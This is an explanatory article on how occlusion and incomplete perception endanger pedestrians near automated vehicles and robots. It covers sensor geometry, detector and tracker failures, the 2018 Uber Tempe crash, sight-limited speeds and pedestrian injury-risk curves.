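# Occlusion and incomplete perception as a safety problem for autonomous robots and vehicles near people

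## What occlusion is and how it differs from other gaps in perception

Occlusion occurs when one object blocks a sensor's line of sight to another object or area. The blocking object, such as a parked van, a wall, a queue of cars or a pedestrian, is called the occluder. A robot or automated vehicle moving among people may therefore have no data about somebody standing a few metres away, but it still has to choose a speed. Human drivers face the same problem whenever they pass a row of parked cars, and they handle it partly by slowing down and partly by accepting the risk. An automated machine does what its designers built or trained it to do, so they have to decide in advance how it should act towards people it cannot sense.

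Such a machine works in a chain of steps. Sensors take measurements, detection finds objects in them, and classification labels each object as, for example, a pedestrian, cyclist or vehicle. Tracking links detections of the same object over time to estimate its position and speed. Prediction estimates where the object will go over the next few seconds, and planning then chooses a path and speed that avoid it. In a car with an automated driving system (the hardware and software that perform the whole driving task without a human driver, within stated conditions), the chain runs many times a second.

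Occlusion affects the first step, sensing. The later steps rely entirely on the sensors' output, so if no sensor receives a signal from a person, the system cannot detect them, track them or predict their path. The planner then proceeds as if the person were not there, unless its designers have made it allow for people the sensors may have missed.

### What the sensors measure

In 2018, a test car run by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. The car is a convenient example because the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, published a detailed account of its design. The hardware is old, but the same physics applies to current sensors.

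The car had one lidar on its roof, which covered the full circle to a range of over 100 m. A lidar sends out pulses of laser light and times their reflections. A pulse that comes back after two thirds of a microsecond has reflected off a surface 100 m away. The output is a cloud of points, each with a direction and a distance. Radar times reflections in the same way but uses radio waves. The car's eight radars alternated between a long, narrow scan (up to 180 m, 20 degrees wide) and a shorter, broader one (up to 65 m, 90 degrees wide). Cameras record the light arriving from each direction, which gives the detail needed to read a traffic signal or tell a person from a post. The NTSB gives no fixed range for the car's eleven cameras, because the distance at which a camera can pick out an object depends on the object's size and on the visibility.

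All three kinds of sensor need light or radio waves to travel between the object and the machine. Brick and sheet metal block light and most radio energy. Most sensors cannot see through opaque objects (Wang, Jia and colleagues, 2025, *Safe Driving in Occluded Environments*). Adding sensors to the same roof therefore helps a good deal in darkness but does very little to reveal what is behind a parked van.

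### The hidden part of the map

Wang and colleagues need an exact definition because their paper is about keeping the risk from hidden people below a set limit. They take a map of the surroundings and define the hidden part of it at time step $k$ as

$$H_k = \bar{O}_k \cap \bar{V}(X_k, O_k)$$

Here $O_k$ is the space that objects occupy, $V$ is the space visible from the vehicle's current state $X_k$, and a bar over a set means everything on the map outside that set. So $H_k$ is the part of the map that is neither occupied nor visible.

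In this definition, "occupied" has to mean occupied by objects the vehicle has already detected. Otherwise, the ground under a pedestrian hidden behind a van would count as occupied and be excluded from the hidden set. The definition also covers more than occlusion in the strict sense, because ground beyond the range of every sensor is neither occupied nor visible. Wang and colleagues accept this, defining occlusion in words as "any area that is outside the field of view" of the vehicle's sensors. The notation does allow a narrower version. Since $V$ depends on the objects present, one can compute the visible space for both an empty scene and the real one. The occluders hide the unoccupied ground that is visible in the empty scene but not in the real one.

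Ray casting is the usual way to estimate $V$ from lidar. Software divides the map into small cells and follows each beam outward from the sensor. It marks the cells the beam crosses before reflecting as free, and the cell where it reflects as occupied. The beam gives no information about the cells behind that one, so they stay unknown unless another beam reaches them. Once a free cell drops out of view, its label should return to unknown after a second or two, because somebody may have walked into it.

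The basic error is to classify space only as occupied or free. A program that stores a list of detected objects and treats all other ground as drivable cannot record that it never observed a place, so unknown space counts as free by default. Current systems still do this. *BeyondSight* (Papais, 2026) shows a case involving SparseDrive, a model that learns to go from sensor data to a driving plan. Another vehicle completely hides a moving road user that the car had been tracking moments earlier. SparseDrive drops the road user once the direct evidence disappears, and its plan then crosses the path that the road user actually took. This single scene was chosen to show the advantage of a rival model, so it doesn't show how often the failure happens.

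Treating all unknown space as occupied makes a vehicle too cautious. Any street with parked cars has unknown cells close to the lane, and Wang and colleagues note that a vehicle that demanded certainty might be unable to move until it had full information about the hidden area. A model could instead guess what the unknown cells contain, but *What's Hidden Matters* (Chahe, Naes and colleagues, 2026) warns that such guesses can be unreliable and dangerous. Planners need to keep "unknown" as a third value and reason about who might be there. *Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst* (2026) calls for plans that provably avoid collisions with hidden road users who obey the traffic rules, without overly conservative driving.

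### How much one van hides

The geometry is that of any shadow. Take the sensor as a single point and put a van 2 m wide squarely across its line of sight, 10 m away. The two rays that graze the van's edges keep spreading apart behind it. At twice the distance they are twice as far apart, so at 20 m the van hides a strip 4 m wide. In general, an occluder of width $w$ at distance $d$ hides a width of

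$$w \times \frac{D}{d}$$

at any greater distance $D$. The same van at 5 m would hide 8 m at the 20 m mark. Nearness can matter more than size: a pedestrian half a metre wide, standing 2.5 m from the sensor, hides the same 4 m strip that the van hides from 10 m.

The shadow changes as the machine moves, and sometimes it grows. If the vehicle drives straight towards the van and closes the gap from 10 m to 5 m, the hidden strip 10 m behind the van widens from 4 m to 6 m. The area behind the van comes into view only when the vehicle moves sideways or draws level with the van.

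The rule also works vertically. If a lidar is 2 m above the road and a car 1.5 m tall is 10 m away, the ray that grazes the car's roof is 1 m above the road at 20 m and meets the road at 40 m. The car completely hides a child less than a metre tall at 20 m, while an adult there is visible from roughly the waist up. An analysis of the Caltech Pedestrian dataset, cited in *An Objective Method for Pedestrian Occlusion Level Classification* (Gilroy, Glavin and colleagues, 2022), found the same pattern in street data, with occluders mostly covering the lower part of a pedestrian and leaving the top visible.

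### Full and partial, fixed and moving

The adult behind the car is partially occluded, meaning that only part of the person is visible. Researchers usually grade partial occlusion by the fraction hidden, but the datasets for training and testing detectors set different thresholds for each level. A pedestrian who is 38% hidden has low occlusion in the EuroCity Persons dataset, partial occlusion in Daimler Tsinghua and heavy occlusion in CityPersons, according to the thresholds that Gilroy and colleagues compiled. A detector's score on "heavily occluded" pedestrians is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which dataset was used.

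The word "hidden" is also ambiguous, because it can mean partly or fully occluded. Chahe and colleagues divide the visible area of a road user by the area of the box drawn around it, and count the road user as hidden when the result is below 0.4. One of their examples, a truck behind a flatbed lorry, scores 0.15. Some of the truck is still in the picture, so a good enough detector could in principle find it. In full occlusion, no part of the road user is in the picture. Only someone who already knows the road user is there can work out a fraction, which is possible when labelling a recording but not on the road. In what follows, a hidden road user is a pedestrian, cyclist or vehicle that may be present in space the machine cannot observe. The definition includes "may" because the machine usually cannot tell whether that space is occupied.

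Occluders can be fixed or moving. Engineers can map buildings and walls in advance. Uber's maps of its test routes included buildings and other static objects, and such a map can mark a blind corner before the car arrives. A parked van is also still, but it isn't on any map and may be gone by the afternoon. Moving occluders are harder to handle because the area they hide moves with them. A bus keeping pace with the car in the next lane can hide the same stretch of kerb for several seconds. Pedestrians in a crowd also hide one another.

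The machine's own body can also block its sensors. The edge of a car's roof hides the ground next to the doors from a lidar mounted in the middle of the roof, and a tall load may block the forward view of a delivery robot or forklift. (Gilroy and colleagues use "self-occlusion" for a different case, in which a pedestrian's arm or leg covers another part of the same body.) Designers usually cover the gap with extra short-range sensors. Uber's car had twelve ultrasonic sensors with a range of 5 m, and cameras for sensing people and objects within the same distance during lane changes, parking and passenger pick-up. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* on the crash, neither the ultrasonic sensors nor the near-range cameras were in use at the time.

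### Gaps that are not occlusion

Limited sensor range also leaves unknown space, but that space begins far from the car. A car has time to respond to a pedestrian who comes into lidar range at 100 m, but one who steps out from behind a van may first appear only 10 m away.

Poor visibility from darkness, glare, fog or heavy rain weakens a sensor's view by degrees and affects some sensors much more than others. Chahe and colleagues list weather and lighting as types of occlusion, along with other road users and landmarks. That works for labelling images, but the difference between poor visibility and a blocked view matters for safety because a company can choose not to drive in bad weather. Uber, for example, excluded heavy rain and snow from its operational design domain, the set of conditions in which a system is designed to operate. Avoiding objects that block the view, such as parked vans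 in a city, would be much harder.

The remaining gap is failure to recognise something in plain view. Gilroy and colleagues saw a mild form of this when their software missed pedestrians whose outlines closely matched the background. The Tempe crash is the best-documented fatal case, though people sometimes mistakenly think the car could not have seen the pedestrian.

On the evening of 18 March 2018 Elaine Herzberg, aged 49, was pushing a bicycle across a wide road, away from any crosswalk. Uber's car, a modified Volvo sport utility vehicle with a human operator on board to supervise it, was approaching at about 44 mph. The NTSB reconstructed what its automated driving system made of her:

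| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (radar) | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object (lidar) | Static |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Static |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and unknown object | Alternating between static and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Static |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
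| 1.5 | Unknown object | Static, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane; the system recognises an emergency |

The NTSB's sight-line analysis found that the pedestrian was in clear view from the driver's seat from the moment the system first detected her, about 350 feet (107 m) ahead, until the impact. The system never classified her as a pedestrian. Each time it changed her label, it discarded the record of her earlier positions, which showed that she was walking steadily across the road. It was also not designed to account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. On a map of free, occupied and unknown space, she would have been in an occupied cell throughout. The errors occurred after sensing, in classification, tracking and prediction.

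There was a visibility gap as well, but only in one type of sensor. On the forward camera's recording she appears about 2 seconds before impact. Radar and lidar do not need daylight, and both had picked her up more than 3 seconds earlier than that. (The human eye would have done better than the recording too: investigators who visited the site at night found it considerably brighter than the video suggests.)

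Uber later ran the sensor data from the crash through a revised version of its software. Uber says the new version identified her as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before impact and would have braked in time. Nobody outside the company seems to have repeated this test, but the method is a practical way to tell a recognition failure from an occlusion. If better software can find the person in the recorded data, the sensors detected them and the original software failed to recognize them. When a van hides someone completely, the recording contains no direct trace of them until they emerge, and better software can only recognize them sooner after that point.

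That delay mattered in Uber's design. When avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 m/s², the system withheld braking for one second while it checked for a false alarm and gave the operator a chance to take over. The NTSB gives an initially obscured pedestrian darting in front of the car as an example of when gentle adjustments might not be enough. At 45 mph, the top speed Uber allowed in its Tempe tests, a car travels 20 m in that second, twice the distance to the van in the example above.

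## How occlusion causes miscounts, lost tracks and late detections

Many road users are only partly occluded, or disappear for a second or two. The software has some data about them but can still get their number, position or speed wrong. Errors in early processing stages carry forward to the planner.

### Missing or misjudging someone in partial view

A detector is usually a neural network that draws a box around each object in a camera image or lidar scan and gives the box a confidence score. Software discards boxes that score below a chosen threshold. When a car hides a pedestrian's legs, the network has less information and the score tends to fall. If it falls below the threshold, the pedestrian can go undetected.

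*Occlusion for Free* (Onyenweaku, Adele and colleagues, 2026) measured how often a detector misses occluded pedestrians in KITTI, a dataset of German street scenes. People labelled each pedestrian by eye as fully visible, partly occluded or largely occluded. YOLOv8x, a widely used camera detector, missed 3% of the fully visible pedestrians, 10% of the partly occluded and 27% of the largely occluded. A miss is likely to repeat, because a parked van hides much the same part of a pedestrian from one frame to the next. If misses were independent between frames, even the 27% rate would hardly matter, because the chance of five misses in a row would be about 0.1%.

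The nuScenes dataset includes vehicles and labels how much of each object the cameras can see, using finer levels. It contains 1,000 scenes of 20 seconds each from Boston and Singapore, recorded with six cameras, a lidar and five radars (*Open-vocabulary 3D object detection with promptable segmentation*, 2026). A detection is correct if its centre is close enough to the object's true centre on the ground, and the benchmark averages the results for limits of 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 m. *ALIGN* (Baek, Jang and colleagues, 2025) breaks down the results of CMT-Large, a strong detector that combines cameras and lidar. The scores are average precision, which rises as a detector finds more of the objects, falls with false alarms, and is 100 for a perfect detector.

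| Share of object visible | Share of all objects | Cars | Pedestrians | Bicycles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80–100% | 55.7% | 93.5 | 92.7 | 83.6 |
| 60–80% | 14.6% | 79.3 | 71.0 | 48.5 |
| 40–60% | 10.5% | 64.8 | 64.0 | 29.4 |
| 0–40% | 19.2% | 49.7 | 56.8 | 19.0 |

The detection score for pedestrians falls by more than 20 points when their visible share drops one level from the top. Cars score lower than pedestrians at the lowest visibility level, probably because the centre of a mostly hidden car is hard to locate, whereas any visible part of a pedestrian is close to the centre. ALIGN, a method for improving detection of occluded objects, starts the detector's search where lidar points and outlines in the image agree. It raised the lowest car score only from 49.7 to 51.1.

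Distance may explain some of the decline, since the occluded pedestrians in KITTI were 16.9 m away on average and the visible ones 13.2 m. However, the table leaves out the hardest cases, because standard nuScenes scoring excludes objects with no lidar or radar returns. Papais estimates that about 30% of the road users in nuScenes are completely unobservable at any given moment, although this includes some that are out of range.

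Older results show the same pattern. *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection* (Feifel, Franke and colleagues, 2025) compiles scores from 2018 to 2022 on CityPersons, which groups pedestrians by how much of their bounding box is visible. The scores are miss rates averaged over nine settings, from one false alarm per hundred images to one per image. CSP, a detector from 2019, missed 7.3% of pedestrians who were at least 90% visible, 10.4% of those between 65% and 90% visible, and 49.3% of those less than 65% visible. By 2022, the best detector in the list missed 32.6% of this last group. The same detector missed only 8.7% on the "reasonable" subset, which researchers usually quote and which excludes everyone less than 65% visible.

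Which part of the body is hidden also matters. In *Beyond Overall Accuracy*, Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues (2025) ran eight detectors on 194,909 pedestrians from European cities, whose labels give the visibility of 17 points on the body. Miss rates rose more when the lower body was hidden than when the upper body or head was. For Cascade R-CNN, the best of the eight, the miss rate at a confidence threshold of 0.5 was 9.6 percentage points higher when the right knee was hidden and 7.6 points higher when the right shoulder was hidden. This is a problem on streets with parked cars, where the legs are usually the part hidden.

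A detector can also find a person but get their size wrong, which can throw off the distance estimate. A camera-only system can estimate distance as $fS/h$, where $f$ is the focal length in pixels, $S$ is a typical person's height and $h$ is the height of the bounding box in pixels. A box that covers only the visible part of the body is too short, so the person seems too far away. If the box is 10% too short, somebody 20 m away appears to be about 22 m away. In the KITTI tests, 15% of the boxes around largely occluded pedestrians were more than 10% too short, compared with 1% for fully visible ones.

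A depth network, which estimates the distance of every pixel in a camera image, makes the opposite error because the nearest surface inside an occluded pedestrian's box often belongs to the occluder. In one KITTI frame, box height put a pedestrian at 20.8 m while the depth network gave 13.6 m. Onyenweaku and colleagues use this disagreement to flag occlusion. Given one heavily occluded and one fully visible pedestrian, their method picks out the occluded one about 91% of the time. A robot could treat a flagged person's position as less certain. However, on a recording from the team's own robot, the method did no better than flagging the smallest boxes. It also needs a box, so it can't help with the 27% that the detector missed.

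### Two road users counted as one

Detectors often return several slightly shifted boxes for the same object, and the software has to reduce them to one. The usual method is non-maximum suppression, which goes back to at least 1994 according to *Learning non-maximum suppression* (2017). The software keeps the box with the highest score. For every other box, it divides the area the two boxes share by the total area they cover, a ratio known as intersection over union. If the ratio is above a threshold, often 0.5, it deletes the lower-scoring box. It then repeats this with the highest-scoring box that remains.

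Suppose a camera records two cars, one partly behind the other. In the image each has a box 4 units long and 2 units high, and one box is 1 unit further to the side. The boxes share an area of 3 × 2 = 6. Each has an area of 8, so together they cover 8 + 8 − 6 = 10, and the overlap is

$$\frac{6}{10} = 0.6$$

With a threshold of 0.5, the software treats the boxes as duplicates and deletes one, usually the one for the car behind, which scores lower because less of it is visible. The system then counts one car, even though the detector found both. A robot waiting to cross might set off after the first car has passed.

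For two equal boxes of length $L$, shifted by $s$ along their length, the overlap is $(L-s)/(L+s)$. A threshold of 0.5 therefore merges any two cars whose boxes are shifted by less than a third of their length. Raising the threshold to 0.7 would keep the second car in the example. But if the detector had drawn two boxes 1 unit apart around a single car, the higher threshold would keep both and count the car twice. No single threshold works for both cases. *FeatureNMS* (2020) points out that the rule assumes distinct objects do not overlap much, which is false in crowds, and proposes using learned features of the boxes to help tell objects apart.

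The problem should be smaller for systems that compare objects on a map seen from above, since two cars cannot occupy the same ground. But this depends on accurate distances. If a camera-only system places the rear car at the same distance as the car in front, their outlines on the map may overlap.

Some newer detectors skip this step. YOLOv10 does so with a small loss of accuracy, as *Tracking the Unseen* (Mohammed, Mohammed and colleagues, 2026) notes. A network can still merge neighbouring people before it draws any boxes. *DensePed-Lite* (2026) shows crowd images in which a baseline detector responds to several overlapping pedestrians with a single diffuse blob. The paper's proposed method separates them better, but the evidence for this is a handful of example images.

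### Losing track of someone who is still there

A tracker predicts where each known object will be in the next frame and looks for a detection that matches. The prediction usually comes from a Kalman filter, which commonly assumes steady motion and updates its estimate with each new detection. Many trackers match by overlap between the predicted and detected boxes. If an object has no match, the tracker can continue with predictions alone, but it deletes the track after a set number of unmatched frames. *Easy-Poly* (2025) calls this limit the "max-age".

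Other trackers keep a running probability that each object exists. *Occlusion-Aware Multi-Object Tracking via Expected Probability of Detection* (Krejčí, Kost and colleagues, 2025) uses a basic filter of this type as a baseline. The filter assumes that the detector finds each pedestrian with probability 0.529 in each frame, whether or not the pedestrian is occluded. Each frame without a detection multiplies the odds that the pedestrian exists by 1 − 0.529 = 0.471. Starting from 95%, the probability falls to about 1% after ten such frames, or a third of a second of video at 30 frames per second.

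Krejčí and colleagues instead calculate the probability of detecting each person from the estimated positions of everyone in the scene. If another person is in front of a pedestrian and the chance of detection is only, say, 5%, failing to detect the pedestrian is weak evidence that they have left. After ten frames without a detection, the probability that the pedestrian is still there falls only from 95% to 92%.

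They tested this on three videos from MOT17, a pedestrian-tracking benchmark that gives the visible share of every person in every frame. In the first video, their filter missed 11,261 pedestrian boxes and the basic one missed 12,830. But false boxes rose from 493 to 914, and the number of times a track switched to a different person rose from 33 to 44. These increases are hard to avoid, because a tracker that keeps hidden people for longer will also keep some who have left or turned round, and a vehicle may brake for them.

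The trackers in the same experiment differed widely. Krejčí and colleagues divided each pedestrian between a visible total and an occluded total, so somebody 30% visible counts as 0.3 of a visible pedestrian and 0.7 of an occluded one. In the first video, SORT, a simple tracker from 2016, missed 24% of the visible total and 92% of the occluded total. FastTracker, which also uses each person's appearance and led the public MOT17 rankings, missed 1.5% of the visible total and 12% of the occluded total, but it had the most identity switches of the five trackers in that video. The correct labels for these videos are public and developers often train on these videos, so FastTracker's figures may be better than it would achieve on a new street. The cameras were also fixed, unlike those on a car.

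Even if the tracker keeps the track during an occlusion, it has to predict the object's position accurately enough to match it when it reappears. A car hidden for 2 seconds moves about 28 m at a steady 50 km/h, but only about 22 m if it brakes from that speed at 3 m/s². A tracker that assumes constant speed would then place the predicted box about 6 m too far along the road, which is more than a car's length. The box doesn't overlap the new detection, so the match fails and the tracker starts a new track for the same car.

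*Detector-Integrated Multi-Cue Association for Occlusion-Aware UAV Multi-Object Tracking* (2026) reports that in drone videos of traffic passing under bridges, vehicles hidden for several frames often reappear away from their predicted positions. Trackers that rely on motion and overlap then treat them as new vehicles. The paper's tracker also uses re-identification, which compares the appearance of a new detection with a stored description of each lost object. In five other examples, four vehicles kept their identities after passing behind a tree, a van, a traffic-light board and a toll-station roof. The fifth was hidden for 50 frames and received a new identity.

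Re-identification is difficult in traffic, where many vehicles look alike. Overlap can also corrupt the descriptions a tracker stores. When one pedestrian passes in front of another, the box around the person behind contains pixels from the person in front, and the tracker may save a mixture of the two. *FC-Track* (Ju, Zhao and Namiki, 2026) stops updating descriptions when boxes overlap heavily, then checks whether two overlapping tracks have been swapped. The paper reports far fewer long-term identity switches than existing online trackers.

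When a tracker gives a car a new identity, a system that counts tracks can count that car twice. The system also loses the car's history, as happened with the pedestrian in Tempe when the labels changed, so it has to estimate the car's speed from scratch.

### A slow vehicle hiding a fast one

The shortage of time is worst when the road user behind the occluder is moving fast. Suppose a delivery robot is waiting to cross a one-way road with two lanes. A van is approaching in the near lane at 20 km/h, and a car is overtaking it in the far lane at 60 km/h. Measured straight across the road from the robot's sensor, the van's far side is 4 m away and the car's path is 6 m away. The robot's line of sight past the van's front corner therefore meets the car's path at 6/4 = 1.5 times the van's distance along the road. When the van is 20 m away, the robot can see only the nearest 30 m of the far lane.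 If the car emerges at that moment, it will be level with the robot 1.8 seconds later.

One detection gives the car's position but not its speed. Suppose the robot measures position ten times a second, with a typical random error of 0.3 m. Two measurements 0.1 seconds apart give a speed with a typical error of

$$\frac{\sqrt{2} \times 0.3}{0.1} \approx 4.2 \text{ m/s}$$

or about 15 km/h. Fitting a straight line through five measurements reduces the error to about 1 m/s. But the fifth measurement comes 0.4 seconds after the first, and by then the car has travelled almost 7 m.

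The robot can also underestimate the car's speed while the car is still coming out from behind the van. The edge of the visible stretch moves towards the robot at 1.5 times the van's speed, or 30 km/h. If the detector draws a box around only the visible part of the car, the front of the box moves with the car's bumper at 60 km/h and the back moves with this edge at 30 km/h. The centre of the box moves at the average, 45 km/h, so the robot would predict that the car will arrive in 2.4 seconds instead of 1.8. The error lasts until the whole car is in view, about half a second for a car 4.5 m long.

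Automotive radar can shorten the delay because it measures approach speed directly from the change in frequency of the reflected wave, but it can usually do this only once the car has emerged.

### What extra sensors, memory and amodal detection can fix

Multiple sensors are most useful when one of them fails or gets a poor signal. *Evaluating the Impact of Weather-Induced Sensor Occlusion on BEVFusion* (2025) tested a camera-lidar detector on nuScenes with simulated obstructions, such as fog or dirt, over one sensor at a time. The detector's average precision fell from 68.5 to 65.7 with the cameras obscured and to 50.1 with the lidar obscured. Neither sensor can detect a person completely hidden behind a van, but lidar can measure the distance to the visible parts of a partly hidden road user, which helps to separate two overlapping vehicles.

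A depth estimate computed from the camera image adds no new measurement. When Onyenweaku and colleagues fed such estimates into YOLOv8x, its accuracy fell by 2.3 points. Training with artificially masked pedestrians gained 4.1 points on the hard cases in KITTI but gave no benefit on those in CityPersons.

Memory over time addresses a different problem, which is keeping track of road users the vehicle has seen before but can no longer see. Training data has held this back. Standard nuScenes practice drops road users from the labels once lidar and radar get no returns from them, and the scoring then counts a correct guess about their position as a false alarm. Training this way encourages a model to stop tracking road users once they are hidden. Papais filled in the missing labels by estimating each road user's path between sightings, or for a short time after the last one.

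SparseDrive, the model that dropped a hidden road user in the earlier example, scored 0 out of 1 for unobservable road users after standard training. Papais's model, BeyondSight, builds on SparseDrive and carries each road user forward from one frame to the next. It scored 0.249 for unobservable road users and 0.421 for observable ones. Both the new labels and the carry-forward step mattered. Retraining SparseDrive on the new labels raised its score only to 0.021, and adding the carry-forward step without the new labels left it at 0.

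Planning also improved. In 600 samples where a hidden road user's path came near the car's plan, the average collision rate fell from 0.163% to 0.08%. These are collisions between a planned path and recorded traffic, so nobody could react to the car. The hidden positions are also reconstructions, and the scoring allows larger errors the longer a road user is hidden. Papais's labels assume roughly continuous motion, so they may miss a cyclist who stops or turns behind a bus. During a long occlusion, the remembered position can drift, or the road user may no longer be there. Tracking through long, complete occlusion "remains an open problem", according to *SAMOFT* (2026).

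Amodal detection estimates the full extent of an object from the part that shows. It would correct the speed error in the van example, because the centre of a full-length box moves with the car. It also helps with boxes that are too short. Training is difficult because people disagree about where the hidden parts are, and labelling them is expensive. *Perception Beyond the Visible* (2026) describes a large synthetic dataset built for this reason, and a method that separates a scene into layers according to which object blocks which. The method improved the outlining of occluded objects by about 5 percentage points.

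The gains are uneven across road users. *AmodalBox* (2026) labels full-size 3D boxes automatically from partial lidar data. Detectors trained on its labels beat those trained with an earlier labelling method by 18.6 points on vehicles and 19.9 on cyclists, but did worse on pedestrians. In nuScenes, 79% of pedestrians have at most 15 lidar points on them, too few for the method to align a body shape. Fitting a tight box around the visible points for these pedestrians raised the score from 46.7 to 62.0, but such a box does not estimate what is hidden.

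*Counting Through Occlusion* (Arib, Akter and colleagues, 2025) shows that leading counting methods include only visible objects. Vision-language models, which others have tried using to judge when to cross a road, also do badly on such tests. The paper's method tries to count hidden objects by using the visible surroundings and a description of the target to estimate what the network would have computed if the hidden area were visible. It roughly halved the average counting error on car-park images with parts masked out. However, the software receives a map of the masked area, and the many similar cars in a car park make the hidden ones easier to guess. A vehicle also can't use a plausible total to determine whether a particular gap contains a child.

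All of these methods need some trace of the road user in the current data or in memory. There may be no trace of a child who was already standing behind a parked van when the car turned into the street.

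## How fast a vehicle can safely pass a place it cannot see into

The safe speed for passing the parked van depends on the car's stopping distance and on how quickly a child could get in front of the car.

### Stopping within the clear distance

A vehicle keeps moving at its full speed $v$ during the reaction time $t$, and so covers a distance $vt$ before it starts to slow. It then brakes at a rate $a$ and covers a further $v^2/(2a)$. If the nearest point where somebody could enter its path is a distance $D$ ahead, the vehicle can stop in time when

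$$vt + \frac{v^2}{2a} \le D$$

Solving for $v$ gives the sight-limited speed, the highest speed from which the vehicle can stop within the distance it can see to be clear:

$$v = \sqrt{a^2t^2 + 2aD} - at$$

If a vehicle has 5 m of clear distance and brakes hard on a dry road at 7 m/s², a system with a reaction time of 0.3 seconds can travel at about 6.5 m/s (23 km/h) and still stop in time. With a reaction time of 1.0 second, the limit is 3.9 m/s (14 km/h), and the car travels 3.9 of the 5 m before it starts braking. Adding a one-second delay like the one in Uber's design to the faster system would halve its limit to 3.3 m/s.

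The reaction time has to cover everything from the first sensor signal to the moment the car slows. Graubohm, Salem and colleagues note in *On Assumptions with Respect to Occlusions in Urban Environments* (2023) that a perception system may classify and track a new road user in 0.4 seconds or less. They still assume one second, because the brakes need time to respond and a real car follows the speed limit its software calculates with some delay. For braking, they use 6.5 m/s² for an ordinary car but note that winter roads can allow less than 1 m/s². At 1 m/s², the 0.3-second system in the example would have to slow to 2.9 m/s.

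### The pedestrian's speed and the gap at the side

Someone can enter a lane from beside a row of parked cars even when the lane itself is visibly clear for 100 m. If a pedestrian comes into view at the edge of the parked cars and moves at speed $u$ across the gap $d$ between those cars and the vehicle's path, they reach the path after $T = d/u$.

Graubohm and colleagues therefore check whether the car's front will pass the crossing point before the pedestrian can get there. If it will, they ignore that gap between the parked cars when setting the speed. The pedestrian could still run into the car's side, but that can happen even to a stationary car.

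At a steady speed, then, the car gets past any crossing point closer than $vT$, and it can stop for any crossing point beyond its stopping distance. In between there may be a stretch where it can do neither. That stretch disappears when $vT$ is at least as long as the stopping distance, which simplifies to

$$v \le 2a(T - t)$$

The child dummy in a standard European test of automatic emergency braking moves at 5 km/h. Graubohm and colleagues note that even young children can run twice as fast. With braking at 7 m/s², the formula gives these limits:

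| Gap to parked cars | Child at 5 km/h, reaction 0.3 s | Child at 10 km/h, reaction 0.3 s | Child at 5 km/h, reaction 1.0 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m | 3 km/h | None | None |
| 1.0 m | 21 km/h | 3 km/h | None |
| 1.5 m | 39 km/h | 12 km/h | 4 km/h |
| 2.0 m | 57 km/h | 21 km/h | 22 km/h |

"None" in the table means that the child can reach the car's path before the car reacts, so no steady speed removes the danger. The car would have to creep forward until its sensors could see round the corner. The safe speed also depends heavily on how fast the child is assumed to move. At a gap of 1 m, it is seven times higher for a walking child than for a running one.

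Moving away from the parked cars also lets the sensors see round them sooner. Suppose a child stands 1 m beyond the far corner of a parked van and 0.5 m back from the line of its side. A car 2 m wide, with a lidar in the middle of its roof 2 m behind the front bumper, passes 1 m from the van. The lidar is 2 m out from the van's side, so by similar triangles it first sees the child when it is 2 × 1/0.5 = 4 m short of the corner. The child is then 5 m ahead of the lidar but only 3 m ahead of the bumper, so $D$ is 3 m.

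If the car moves another metre out, $D$ rises to 5 m, and the sight-limited speed for the 0.3-second system rises from 4.7 to 6.5 m/s. Narrow streets with oncoming traffic often leave no room to do this. A sensor on the front corner furthest from the van would give a $D$ of 7 m without changing the car's position in the lane. Graubohm and colleagues also conclude that cars need wide-angle sensors at the front, since sensors on the roof or behind the windscreen would force them to slow much more at small gaps.

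### If the car cannot stop

A car that is too close to stop may still lose some speed. When $D$ is longer than $vt$ but shorter than the full stopping distance, the impact speed is

$$v_{\text{impact}} = \sqrt{v^2 - 2a(D - vt)}$$

When $D$ is shorter than $vt$, the car hits the pedestrian at its original speed.

How much harm that does is a question for crash data. Monfort and Mueller (2024), in *A modern injury risk curve for pedestrian injury in the United States*, analysed 202 US crashes in which the front of a vehicle struck a pedestrian aged 16 or over. Crash databases contain too many severe cases, so they weighted the sample to match national injury figures. For a pedestrian and vehicle that are average for the sample, their formula for the probability of a serious or fatal injury at an impact speed of $s$ km/h is

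$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\,0.460 - 0.091(s - 42.79)}}$$

The next table combines this with the impact speeds for the earlier example, with $D$ = 5 m and braking at 7 m/s².

| Approach speed | Impact speed, reaction 0.3 s | Risk of serious or fatal injury | Impact speed, reaction 1.0 s | Risk of serious or fatal injury |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 km/h | Stops in time | – | 20 km/h | 7% |
| 30 km/h | 21 km/h | 8% | 30 km/h | 16% |
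| 40 km/h | 36 km/h | 25% | 40 km/h | 33% |
| 50 km/h | 48 km/h | 51% | 50 km/h | 55% |

A fast reaction helps most at low speeds. At 50 km/h, the quicker system has less than a metre left for braking, and the two columns are nearly the same.

According to Graubohm and colleagues, the EU's 2022 regulation on fully automated vehicles requires a car to lose at least 20 km/h before it hits a pedestrian who crosses from behind an occluder. They think this is physically impossible in some scenarios. In the table's example, the quicker system loses only 4 km/h from an approach speed of 40 km/h, so a car could meet the requirement only by slowing down before the pedestrian appeared.

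A pedestrian's risk of death is lower than the risk of serious injury but rises more steeply with impact speed. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which funded the same research, reports in its summary, *Vehicle height compounds dangers of speed for pedestrians* (2024), that the chance of dying was 1% at 20 mph (32 km/h), 19% at 35 mph (56 km/h) and over 80% at 50 mph (80 km/h). Road-safety researchers often call an impact speed safe if the risk of serious injury is no more than 10%, and in this sample the risk reached 10% at 15 mph (24 km/h).

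The type of vehicle also matters, mainly at higher speeds. In impacts at 24 km/h, the risk of serious injury was 9% for a car of median height and 11% for a median pickup. At 56 km/h, it was 52% for the car and 91% for the pickup. Slowing to 24 km/h or less near occluders therefore removes most of an automated pickup's extra risk relative to a car.

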